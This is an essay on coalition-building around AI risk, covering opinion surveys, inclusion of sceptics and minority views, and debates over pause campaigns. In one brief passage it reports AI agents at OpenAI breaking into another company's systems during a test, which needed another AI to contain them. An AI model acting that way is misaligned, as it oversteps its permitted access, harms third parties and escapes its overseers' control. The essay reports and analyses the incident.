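# How broad coalitions on AI risk should be, and what excluding minority views does to cooperation

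## Who is in the minority, and what it means to be included

People who campaign on the dangers of artificial intelligence disagree about what the dangers are. Some fear that AI will end humanity, while others find that far-fetched and worry about surveillance, fraud or lost jobs. A group drafting an open letter or planning a march has to decide early whether to include both, because the wording depends on the answer. A computer scientist who thinks the risk negligible will probably not sign a letter that opens with extinction, even if she wants every measure it proposes. But the people who offered to write the letter may lose interest if it leaves extinction out.

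A coalition is a set of people or organisations who act together for a stated aim while keeping their own views and identities. A broad coalition is open to anyone who supports its measures, for whatever reason. A focused coalition is limited to people who share a central concern, here catastrophic risk from AI. Existential risk from AI is the risk that AI causes human extinction, or that people survive but permanently lose control over the future. The negligible-risk view is that this risk is too small to guide policy, whatever other harms AI may do, so someone can hold it and still want strict rules.

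### Five kinds of coalition

What membership demands of a person varies a great deal with the kind of coalition.

Signing a statement means agreeing with its text. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published a single sentence that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Nobody who thinks the risk is negligible can honestly sign that, and *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, quotes the sentence to dispute it. By contrast, a person could support the request in Pacing the Frontier, a July 2026 letter with more than 1,250 signatories, without thinking about extinction at all. The lines quoted in Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* ask for the means to slow AI development if emerging risks require it.

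Joining a protest movement mostly means turning up. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts attendance at Stop the AI Race, a march in San Francisco in March 2026, at somewhere between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Organisers can hardly screen a crowd, and that openness carries risks. In April 2026, police arrested a man over a Molotov cocktail thrown at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, an activist group, which then had to condemn the attack publicly.

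Legislative campaigns need votes, and a vote counts the same whatever the reason behind it. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a bill to halt advanced AI development until a federal regulator exists and to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human cognition and can resist being shut down. Data for Progress polled more than 1,300 likely voters and found that 68% supported the bill, including 63% of Republicans, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. The reported figures do not separate voters who fear extinction from voters who dislike the technology companies.

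People belong to a research field informally, by getting its grants, jobs and invitations, so they can be excluded without anyone deciding to exclude them. In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about the mistakes their community was making, one of the main complaints was "being too insular", according to Transformer.

The marchers in San Francisco wanted each chief executive to promise to pause if all the others did. A pact like this has few members, and it depends on what each company does, hardly at all on what it believes. A company that stays outside and keeps building can undo the pact whether its managers are terrified of extinction or think the risk negligible. Leaving out a sceptical company may therefore make the whole pact fail, whereas a letter that leaves out a sceptic loses only one signature.

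### Four degrees of inclusion

Arguments about who is included also tend to go wrong because "included" can mean at least four things: being heard, being allowed to sign or attend, having a say over the aims (including the power to change the text before anyone signs it), and having a share in the money and the posts. These run roughly from weakest to strongest, but a person can have a later one without having all the earlier ones. For example, an employee may draw a salary from a campaign without any say in its aims.

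A Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents in autumn 2026 is an example of the first degree without the third. thezvi, the newsletter of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists five witnesses. Three came from the circle studying loss of control: the president of METR and the chief executive of Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI models, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. The senators heard them out and, according to one spectator, took them seriously. But the senators also had their own policy interests, and they will write any law.

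People with very different political views can attend the same event. According to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, Sanders and Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, both headlined the Pro-Human Assembly, a forum in Washington in September 2026. Sharing a platform for a day doesn't commit either man to the other's aims or transfer any money.

John Sherman's case shows how someone can lose one degree of inclusion and keep another. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman, a former television producer, as director of public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn the laboratories down. He said he regretted the language. He still presides over the AI Risk Network, runs a nonprofit, and is quoted at length. His main worry is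 extinction, the same as his former employer's, so he was excluded over his rhetoric, and his case shows that sharing a focused coalition's central concern does not guarantee a place in it.

Some disputes about inclusion arise because the two sides mean different degrees of it. An organiser may say "we invited them", and a sceptic may reply that nobody asked her what the letter should call for. Both can be right, because the organiser is talking about attendance and the sceptic is talking about setting the aims.

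### How common each view is

A view is a minority view only relative to a group, and on AI the groups differ enormously.

The main evidence on AI researchers' views is a survey that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the fourth round, which the group ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 replies (about one in ten), and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three pooled versions of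 the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the previous round, surveyed 2,778 researchers, and their median answer was 5%. The median has since doubled, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, so the change in the median probably overstates how far opinion moved.

The headline figures don't show how many of these researchers hold the negligible-risk view. Roughly half put the risk below 10%, but there is no agreed probability at which a risk becomes too small to guide policy, so two researchers who both answer 2% may disagree about whether that is trivial or intolerable. Researchers at the leading AI companies are also probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names. The answers were more than eighteen months old when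 they appeared. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, written about the previous round, objects to the framing of the question. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replies that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method, but concedes that a terse write-up of the 2022 round may have helped those misunderstandings spread.

A team at University College London surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, and according to Portfolio, only 3% named existential risk as their primary concern when they could answer in their own words. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes from the results that they are not. This does not refute AI Impacts' numbers, because the two surveys asked different questions. A researcher can think extinction 10% likely and still worry more about something else. Indeed, in the AI Impacts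 survey itself, 83% of respondents called AI-assisted disinformation a substantial or extreme concern for the next thirty years, while 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

Whether a researcher is in the minority also seems to depend on where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the laboratory staff that it would lead to explosive growth. The sample is too small to give percentages for the field, but the interviews suggest that a sceptic whose views are shared in a university department might be alone in holding them at an AI laboratory.

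The most lopsided group in this evidence is the audience at a Harvard talk on existential risk, described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Before the talk began, the audience answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey, and the median answer was already in the 40–60% band. The attendees were self-selected, and the event's organisers had added a parenthesis about "unimpeded" development to the question. But campaigns recruit from audiences like this one, and a campaign organiser who judges what is normal by such an audience will think a 5% estimate is eccentric, even though it was the median among AI researchers in 2023.

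Expert panels have mostly estimated the risk of outcomes less severe than extinction, so their figures are easy to misquote. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. For 18 of them, they put the probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10% under business as usual. "Catastrophic" meant something like a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on answers from May and June 2026, set the bar at 50 deaths or 100 billion dollars in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62%, and the median superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record on past forecasts, put it at 70%. Someone who holds the negligible-risk view could accept all these estimates, because the thresholds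 are far below extinction.

People who see little or no risk are a sizeable minority of the general public. The research firm Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico on 13–15 September 2026. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian summary, reports that between 22% and 33%, depending on the country, rated the risk of AI destroying humanity as very low or saw none. Between 55% and 65% called it moderate, significant or almost inevitable. Of the 2,064 adults who answered in the United States, 17% called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

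Those interviews took place within about a week of alarming news about AI. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had just resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and a colleague, Evan Hubinger, had publicly put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%, as the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) recounts. Some of the fear measured in the interviews may fade as news coverage declines.

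### Ranking a worry and judging it likely

Two findings about public opinion seem to contradict each other. In 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that works on public attitudes to AI, surveyed more than 10,000 people for *On the Razor's Edge*. The respondents lived in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, according to *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*. Transformer reports that existential risk ranked last among their concerns about AI in every demographic group. In autumn 2026 the American pollster David Shor posted that 64% of voters think it very or somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

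Seismic's result is a ranking and Shor's 64% is a judgement of likelihood, so the difference between them doesn't show that the public changed its mind in a year. A voter who thinks mass job loss is 80% likely may well put human extinction at the bottom of her list of worries, even if she thinks it is 20% likely. Some opinion did move, though. Shor says that the salience of AI rose as much in one week as in the whole year before.

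Shor's own figures include both measures. In the exchange that thezvi reproduces, he says AI now ranks 22nd out of 39 issues in importance to voters, about level with crime. So a majority of voters can think a threat to human survival is likely while AI as a whole sits in the middle of their priorities. This ranking isn't comparable with Seismic's either, since Shor ranked AI among all political issues and Seismic ranked worries within AI. The 64% deserves some caution, because the exchange gives no sample size or dates, and agreeing that it is "somewhat likely" that something "could" pose a threat is a fairly weak claim.

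Ranks also don't show how far apart concerns are. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?* compared 16 concerns among Americans, using data from October 2025. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control stood clearly above the rest, and most of the others were close together. When concerns are that close, the gap between last place and the middle can be tiny.

A low ranking need not mean disbelief. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, offer other explanations for why talk of extinction fails to mobilise people: they avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth, and cannot connect the end of the species to their own lives. Trippenbach and Scala work for Seismic, which campaigns on nearer concerns, so they have a stake in this diagnosis. In a discussion of *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, a commenter questioned high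 rankings too, objecting that placing something among one's top three extinction risks is little evidence of how likely one thinks it is. The person who replied agreed but doubted that it mattered much, since most people find human extinction close to absurd and few have three rival candidates in mind.

### Three minorities with different objections

Three groups get called "the minority" in these disputes, and they object to different things.

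People who hold the negligible-risk view disagree with others about how likely extinction is, while people who put present harms first disagree about which harms should take priority. Many in the second group belong to the AI ethics research community, which overlaps with AI safety. They don't necessarily think extinction is impossible or even very unlikely, but they think that discrimination, lost privacy and bad working conditions are happening now and should come first. A statement that lists both kinds of harm might win them over, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to the word "extinction" appearing at all.

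The third group thinks catastrophe is nearly certain if development continues. Its best-known member is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares. In the six-country poll, an average of 12% of the public agreed that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, fewer than saw little or no risk. Drafters who worry about sceptics often forget this group, but a modest text can lose its support too. To someone who expects everyone to die, a letter in favour of better testing may look like a distraction or like cover for the companies.

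The negligible-risk view is the hardest of the three to fit into a coalition whose founders fear extinction. Richards and colleagues, four AI researchers including a vice president at Google, argued for this view in 2023. They consider extinction by AI extremely unlikely, though not impossible, and begin by noting that researchers disagree about whether superintelligence can exist.

Even if it can, the four reply that the history of life does not support the common argument that more intelligent species wipe out less intelligent ones. Species have driven others extinct by competing for resources, hunting or altering the environment, and intelligence has not been the deciding factor. They argue that AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its electricity, chips and repairs. A superintelligence would presumably notice this and keep its suppliers alive. For humans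 to become dispensable, mining, shipping, power generation and chip-making would all have to run without them, and every step towards such an economy would give people a chance to see the danger and stop. The four also argue that AI cannot hunt people unless someone gives it weapons of mass destruction, which would be reckless even if the machine were unintelligent, and that its effect on the climate depends on how much infrastructure people choose to build.

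They also argue that a focus on superintelligence could take attention from other problems. Legislatures pass only so many laws a year, and a tiny chance of an infinite loss will outweigh every other problem if lawmakers rank risks by multiplying probability by loss. Pascal's wager, the old argument for believing in God just in case he exists, relies on the same reasoning. Rules designed for a hypothetical superintelligence may also fit present problems badly. For instance, limits on the open release of models could reduce transparency and help monopolies.

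The weakest part of the negligible-risk argument is probably the chance to stop, which depends on people noticing in time and acting. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems during a test. Supporters of the negligible-risk view can point out that the company contained the agents and that the intrusion didn't affect mines or power stations. Critics can reply that nobody meant it to happen, and that the company needed another AI system to contain the agents after people had failed, as Information Age reports.

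Richards and colleagues still support some regulation of AI. They want autonomous AI kept out of the nuclear chain of command, everything possible done to stop governments from building autonomous weapons of mass destruction, and public investment in countering manipulation by AI. They even think some research on existential risk is worthwhile. But they reject making extinction by AI a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war, and they oppose controls on AI research modelled on those for nuclear weapons.

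## The case for a broad coalition that agrees on measures, not reasons

Richards and colleagues want to keep autonomous AI out of the nuclear chain of command, and so do many people who fear that AI could cause human extinction. A campaign for that rule can succeed without either group persuading the other about superintelligence. This is the basic case for a broad coalition, and its best theoretical support comes from a scholar's work on judges.

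### Agreement without a shared theory

An incompletely theorised agreement, a term from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, is an agreement on what to do among people who disagree about why. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) starts from the puzzle of how judges manage to produce law when they disagree, often irreconcilably, about liberty, equality and much else. They also have many cases to decide, little time, and colleagues they must go on working with.

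His answer is that they mostly agree on who wins a case and on a modest reason for it, without trying to settle the deeper theory. People can agree in the same way outside the courtroom, for example on protecting endangered species. One supporter believes that people have obligations to nature, another wants stable ecosystems, and a third hopes that some obscure species will yield a medicine. All three can back the same law without persuading each other.

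Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, explains that judges look for the narrowest reason that will settle the case in front of them. If they disagree about an abstraction, they try something more specific, and they take up larger principles only when necessary. They still give reasons, but two judges can agree that a speed limit of 60 miles an hour makes sense, and that it applies to the driver before them, without sharing a theory of criminal punishment.

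Sunstein also uses the term for looser agreements. People who agree that murder is wrong still disagree about abortion. Legislators setting up an agency have often agreed that its rules should be "reasonable" or "feasible" and left others to work out what that means. People may also accept that government must not discriminate by race but disagree about why, and about what that implies for affirmative action. But Sunstein is mainly interested in agreement on particular outcomes, which a coalition also needs if it wants a law. "Developers must report serious incidents within three days" is more like the speed limit, while "AI should be safe" is a loose agreement like the one about murder.

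The analogy with courts is weak because a judge has to decide the case, whereas a campaigner who dislikes the wording can leave the coalition. Sunstein mentions in a footnote that people with different rationales may each want their own to become part of the law, but he sets aside the resulting bargaining. Coalitions have to deal with it, because members who quarrel over whose reason goes in the opening paragraph may never get to the measures.

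### Applying the idea to AI

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy with two groups of researchers in mind, one concerned with near-term problems such as biased algorithms and the other with long-term ones such as the dangers of far more capable systems. They argue that an incompletely theorised agreement makes sense when the underlying disagreement looks unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. They think AI policy meets both conditions, though they concede that others may dispute the urgency.

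They name four areas where both groups could back the same policies. Both might want researchers to take more care before publishing work that others could misuse, one group because of fraud and abuse, the other because of where the open development of advanced AI could lead. The two groups have already worked together for international rules on military AI, and both have reason to fight AI-generated disinformation. They might also both want to restrict tools that steer what people see and believe. A critic of surveillance objects to those tools today, while someone concerned with the long term worries that a future generation could use them to lock in its values permanently.

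Stix and Maas assume that a community influences policy more when it presents a united front, and they cite three historical cases in support. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled publicly in 2003 and arguably lost a chance to interest politicians in developing the technology responsibly. Biologists met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and set shared standards for recombinant DNA research, which involves splicing genes. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems agreed closely on concrete goals, won over key officials, and so prepared the ground for the 1972 treaty limiting those systems. Three hand-picked cases can't show that unity made the difference, and governments had their own reasons to want the treaty. But the missile case fits the theory well, because the scientists agreed on policy.

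Stix and Maas acknowledge that this approach has risks. An agreement that skips the underlying dispute may break down suddenly when a new question comes up, because nobody has worked out how far the agreement extends. It may also end discussion too early, since two groups that settle quickly on one policy might both have come to prefer another if they had kept talking. The worst outcome, in their view, is agreement on something like "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which hides the disagreement without producing a policy. They propose tying every agreement to specifics, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

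Three earlier papers had tried to bring the same two groups together in other ways. *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) proposed a different division. In Baum's view, the important division is between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and people who develop it for the good of society. Everyone in the second group, whether they focus on near-term or long-term AI, could cooperate to make concern for society normal among AI researchers, do technical research that would make any AI system more beneficial, and get people who understand AI into government. Baum thinks emphasising near-term AI will often help, because researchers and officials already care about it. He also expects some of the people this attracts to start caring about future generations. A sceptic could reasonably call that recruitment, whereas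 Sunstein's model doesn't require anyone to change their views.

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh appealed to each side's interests. They argued that people who care about the long term should pay attention to the policies and collaborations being developed now, because these could significantly affect long-term outcomes. People who work on present problems could use the other side's forecasts and contingency plans. They therefore want each side to take the other's work seriously, which is more than Sunstein asks.

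Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four things: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme. Somebody who studies what today's algorithms will do to inequality over several generations fits neither camp. The confusion also leads people to mistake what they disagree about. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two men really disagreed about how important and feasible it is to work on the problem today.

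Prunkl and Whittlestone want people to spell out their disagreements, while Stix and Maas want to suspend them. A coalition can do both, and probably should. Members who know exactly where they differ can predict which question will split them, and a hasty agreement tends to leave those differences unclear.

All four proposals deal mainly with people who rank harms differently, and much less with people who think the risk is negligible. But Stix and Maas say their method suits scientific uncertainty as well as moral dispute, so in principle it can include both groups.

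### More aims or fewer

Some campaigners make a more combative argument for breadth. They say biased software, lost jobs and a rogue superintelligence would all come from a handful of unaccountable companies that make decisions for everyone. On this view, the companies do damage if they put stupid systems in charge of things, while talk of a glorious future distracts from it, and they are risking everyone's lives if the systems are close to superintelligence. Either way, they argue, the public has to restrain the same companies and can use many of the same tools, including liability for harmful outputs, competition law, controls on computing power and copyright suits. Supporters cite solar geoengineering, which means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, and credit fairly small coalitions with stopping its development for a decade.

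This argument is more useful for identifying an opponent than for choosing a demand. Competition law might weaken the largest company by strengthening three rivals, and someone who fears a race to superintelligence would count that as a loss. Releasing models openly may also weaken monopolies, but nobody can recall a dangerous model after its release.

The campaign around Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tries to become broad by leaving issues out. *Keep the Coalition Large*, a web page that accompanies the book, rejects the proposal that the campaign also oppose AI art and robotic weapons to simplify its message. The campaigners want to ban superintelligence, and they will work with people who hold any view on AI art, drones, self-driving cars or AI in schools, provided nobody makes agreement on those subjects a condition of working together. Their model is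 the cooperation between East and West during the Cold War. Each side thought the other a terrible threat, but both treated nuclear war as a different kind of threat, and they cooperated on a direct line between Washington and Moscow and on non-proliferation treaties.

*If Anyone Builds It* describes a coalition whose members can differ widely on everything except its aim. The campaigners appeal to everyone who doesn't want humanity to go extinct. Hardly anyone does want that, but people disagree about whether superintelligence would cause it, and anyone who thinks it wouldn't has much less reason to want the ban. The Cold War comparison doesn't address this disagreement, because both superpowers already believed that nuclear weapons could destroy them.

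Alex McCoy, who builds support on the left for the political advocacy group Humans First, would rather take on more issues. He told Transformer that AI safety will never match the industry's money and influence unless it allies itself with constituencies that have power of their own. One network of pro-AI political funds, Leading the Future, claims to have raised $140 million. McCoy expects Congress to act on AI in any case, and he thinks the organised groups that turn up will shape the law. He expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He attributes these problems to unaccountable investors and executives who are concentrating power in their companies, and he thinks people who fear extinction are trying to address the same cause.

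John Sherman, whose main worry is extinction, has reached a similar conclusion. "I think we have to take side roads to get to the destination," he told Transformer. Transformer illustrates this with an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about AI at his office, a data centre is going up behind the local school, and a daughter at college talks of dropping out to work in construction. Each of them could want AI companies restrained without first worrying about superintelligence.

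Existential risk ranked last among the public's worries in Seismic's survey, so McCoy and Sherman are probably right that it can't sustain a mass movement by itself. It is less clear that people who join to stop a data centre will stay to campaign for anything else once they have succeeded, and the fear that they won't is a large part of the argument for a focused coalition.

Felix De Simone, the organising director of PauseAI US, describes the group as a big tent. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* paraphrases him as saying that it welcomes anyone concerned about AI, for whatever reason, who agrees with the solutions it proposes. The main one is a pause in the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. Someone who doubts that AI will cause extinction but wants the pause to protect jobs would therefore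 qualify, while a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 20% but thinks a pause would backfire would not. De Simone, who used to work in environmental policy, also wants the message to stay bipartisan, because climate change became a partisan issue in the United States.

Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that the climate movement holds together because its many factions share one goal, to slow and reverse global warming. She is unsure whether people concerned about AI could ever agree on a single goal. A pause in AI development is an obvious candidate, but striking screenwriters and people living near a data centre may not much care whether anyone builds AGI.

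### Two texts and who could sign them

A public text sets a sharper boundary around a coalition than a membership rule does, because people read the text closely before signing it. Two texts published eight years apart set that boundary in different places.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter on research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI. The letter describes recent progress in areas such as speech recognition and self-driving vehicles, then possible benefits, including an end to disease and poverty. It mentions dangers only as "potential pitfalls" and does not use the word "extinction". The signatories recommend more research to ensure that AI systems do what people want, and add that useful work can start now. An accompanying research agenda does discuss losing control of superintelligent machines,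 but people could sign the letter without believing in that risk.

The 2015 signatories recommended research, but the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement proposes no measures. Its signatories called for mitigating the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

The different wordings attracted different signatories. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk signed the 2015 letter, and so did Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, who has for years dismissed the idea that AI will wipe out humanity. LeCun did not sign the 2023 statement, but the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center said it wanted to make it easier to voice concern about the most severe risks. Excluding sceptics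 served that purpose, because a sentence that LeCun could sign would not have shown that anybody feared extinction.

The two texts are near opposites in Sunstein's terms. The 2015 signatories agreed on something to do without having to give their reasons. The 2023 statement named a danger and left open what to do about it, so the head of a company racing to build advanced AI could sign the same sentence as a scientist who wanted to restrain that company. The 2015 letter also illustrates Stix and Maas's warning about vagueness, because very few AI researchers would oppose research into making AI beneficial.

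### Why someone who sees little risk might join

Even a small risk of extinction may be worth paying to avoid. World output is about $100 trillion a year. If human survival is worth just ten years of that output, or $1 quadrillion, then removing a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction would be worth $1 trillion.

The calculation assumes that the measure removes the whole risk. A reporting rule that cut the risk by 1% would be worth $10 billion on otherwise the same assumptions. That is still a lot, but the figure depends on a guess about how well the rule works as well as a guess about the danger. Richards and colleagues' comparison with Pascal's wager also becomes more apt as the probability falls. People routinely insure against one-in-a-thousand risks, but at one in a billion the reasoning starts to look like the wager.

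Doubt about one's own estimate is probably a better reason to join. A sceptic might put the risk at one in ten thousand but allow a 5% chance that she is mistaken and that 10%, the median answer in AI Impacts' latest survey, is about right. Her overall estimate should then be roughly 0.5%, about fifty times her first figure. She might reply that her first figure already allowed for error, or that the other side could be just as wrong about the drawbacks of its measures.

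She may also have a more practical motive. If governments are going to regulate AI anyway, someone who likes the technology may prefer to help write the rules rather than leave that to people who hate it.

### Which measures depend on the extinction premise

A sceptic will find these reasons more persuasive if the measure also does something she already wants. One can check this by removing the premise that AI might cause extinction and seeing what argument remains.

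| Measure | Argument that remains | What supporters may still dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Break-ins and faulty systems harm people now | What counts as serious |
| Independent audits | Discrimination, poor security, loss of privacy | What the auditors should test for |
| Keeping AI out of nuclear command | A stupid machine could also start a war | Very little |
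| Limits on open release of models | Criminals could misuse them | Lost transparency, help for monopolies |
| A halt until a regulator exists | Time to write rules and protect workers | When the halt should end |
| A lasting ban on superintelligence | Concentrated power, mass unemployment | Whether superintelligence is possible or dangerous |

Coalition members can easily agree on incident reporting. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, that company had good reason to want the facts, whatever its managers thought about extinction risk. Members can also agree on audits, although they disagree again about what the auditors should look for. One member wants to know whether a model discriminates against female job applicants, and another wants to know whether it would resist a shutdown. They can settle this by increasing the budget so that auditors can test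 for both.

The halt in Sanders and Casar's bill is an intermediate case. Someone who expects AI to cause mass unemployment and nothing worse could support it as a way to gain time, but she would want it to end once the new regulator had dealt with job losses. Someone who fears extinction might want it to last until somebody shows how to control a superintelligence, which could take decades.

Most of the case for a lasting ban on superintelligence depends on the premise that it could cause human extinction. Without that premise, the ban would either prevent nothing, because superintelligence is impossible, or give up any benefits of a harmless technology. Either way, governments would have to monitor chips, data centres and perhaps research to enforce the ban. Someone who doubts the extinction risk could still support it because she distrusts whoever would own such a machine or fears for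 her profession. But she might change her mind if the state promised to own the machine and share out the income, and the people who fear extinction would then lose her support just when somebody was about to build it.

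## The case for keeping to the central concern

Someone who joins a campaign against superintelligence because she fears for her job may leave once her job is safe. She may also stay and, with thousands of people like her, turn it into a campaign about jobs. The commentator Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), thinks the second outcome is a serious danger. It is one of several reasons he gives why people who fear catastrophe would harm their own cause by organising the public behind it.

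Leicht argues against a popular movement, which isn't quite the same as a broad coalition, since a movement could in principle be huge and still admit only people who fear catastrophe. He doubts this could work. Like Alex McCoy of Humans First, he thinks anyone who wants a large movement will have to appeal to people with more familiar worries.

### Demands that go out of date

In Leicht's account, people who join a movement commit themselves to a vague idea and a specific demand. They judge success by the demand, so leaders who try to change it can look like traitors. This is a problem for AI because the most useful measures depend on facts that keep changing, such as how good Chinese models are, or how companies divide their computing power between training models and running them. Leicht thinks that if campaigners had organised around a pause at the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released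 in 2023, or around rules for any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, their demand would be basically unworkable today. Safety groups have meanwhile asked for measures such as transparency rules and whistleblower protection, which are too modest to rally a crowd.

He compares this with the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union. The campaign united people with very different grievances behind one demand, but they didn't go on to unite behind another, and the UK Independence Party did badly after the referendum. But Nigel Farage, the party's former leader, has since reassembled much of the same coalition in Reform UK, largely around immigration. So a populist movement can change its demands, but probably to whatever its supporters feel strongly about. That doesn't much help someone who wants to move them from one technical rule to a better one.

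In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), Da Rui and Fournes agree with Leicht that no movement can rally behind a hedged list of policies. They write for PauseAI, an international group separate from PauseAI US. Its one demand is a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, ultimately secured by a treaty, though they say they would back a better measure if one emerged. They think the organised voters matter more than the demand, because politicians who can see such voters will find any serious safety law easier to support. PauseAI's demand should age better than a pause at GPT-4, since it isn't tied to a particular model or number. It is much less clear that people who joined to support a pause would follow their leaders to a different demand.

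### Progress that nobody can see

Nobody can count reductions in the risk of extinction, so Leicht concludes that an AI safety movement will tend to drift, with no agreed measure to bring it back. Road-safety campaigners, by contrast, can count deaths. After winning a seat-belt law, they can point to the people still dying to show supporters why they are moving on to car design or speed limits. Leicht also concludes that an AI safety movement may even celebrate setbacks. For example, if a company stopped releasing its most advanced models and used them only internally, protesters might think they had won, although outsiders would then know less about what the company had built.

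This is a real problem, but it favours small groups less than it seems to, because experts can't see the risk either. The advantage of a small group is that a dozen people can change course after one good argument. Compulsory reporting would let everyone count serious incidents, although a falling count could mean either that AI had become safer or that companies had become worse at noticing them.

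### When the bigger partners negotiate

The other worries that would bring people into a safety movement are easier to campaign on than safety is. If the leaders have no clear answer when supporters ask what to do next about loss of control, supporters who simply dislike technology companies will suggest plenty of things to do. Leicht expects the pull toward these other worries to grow as the 2028 presidential election approaches, because he thinks the election will be fairly populist.

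In March 2026 a bill gave him a concrete example. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, presents the bill as a "reasonable pause" in AI development for the safety of humanity. The bill, which came six months before Sanders's bill with Casar, would ban building data centres until Congress passed laws to make AI "safe and effective", share out the economic gains and stop AI from raising electricity bills, as Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* explains. The drafters didn't define "safe" or "effective", or discuss how to reach an international treaty. When they announced the bill, Sanders talked about extinction at length, while Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez used the word "existential" about problems such as immigration enforcement, deepfakes and electricity costs. Transformer concludes that people with traditional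 safety concerns are "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI.

Leicht explains in *Press Play To Continue* (2026) that junior partners do badly because almost every other interest in the coalition has a bigger lobby and more voters. When somebody has to give something up, it will be the people who fear catastrophe. They might get a pause without the export ban, or limits on releasing models but not on using them internally.

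Leicht concedes that with most laws, half of what you wanted is still progress. A pause is different because if only the United States stopped, the chips, money and researchers would eventually end up in another country, possibly one where voters have no say. Preventing that takes a treaty, which is slow, and politicians with primaries coming up will want to pass the domestic part and leave the treaty for later. He therefore thinks the kind of pause a broad coalition could pass would be worse than no pause.

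A reader of *Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply to this essay, pointed out that the Sanders bill would already ban sales of advanced American chips to any country without comparable laws, including laws against existential risks. So the bill includes one of the things Leicht expected the coalition to bargain away. Leicht discusses the ban, but he thinks it would fail as supply chains moved and other countries pooled the chips they already had. The bill's sponsor also fears extinction, so its current text is weak evidence of what would remain after he had negotiated with senators who don't.

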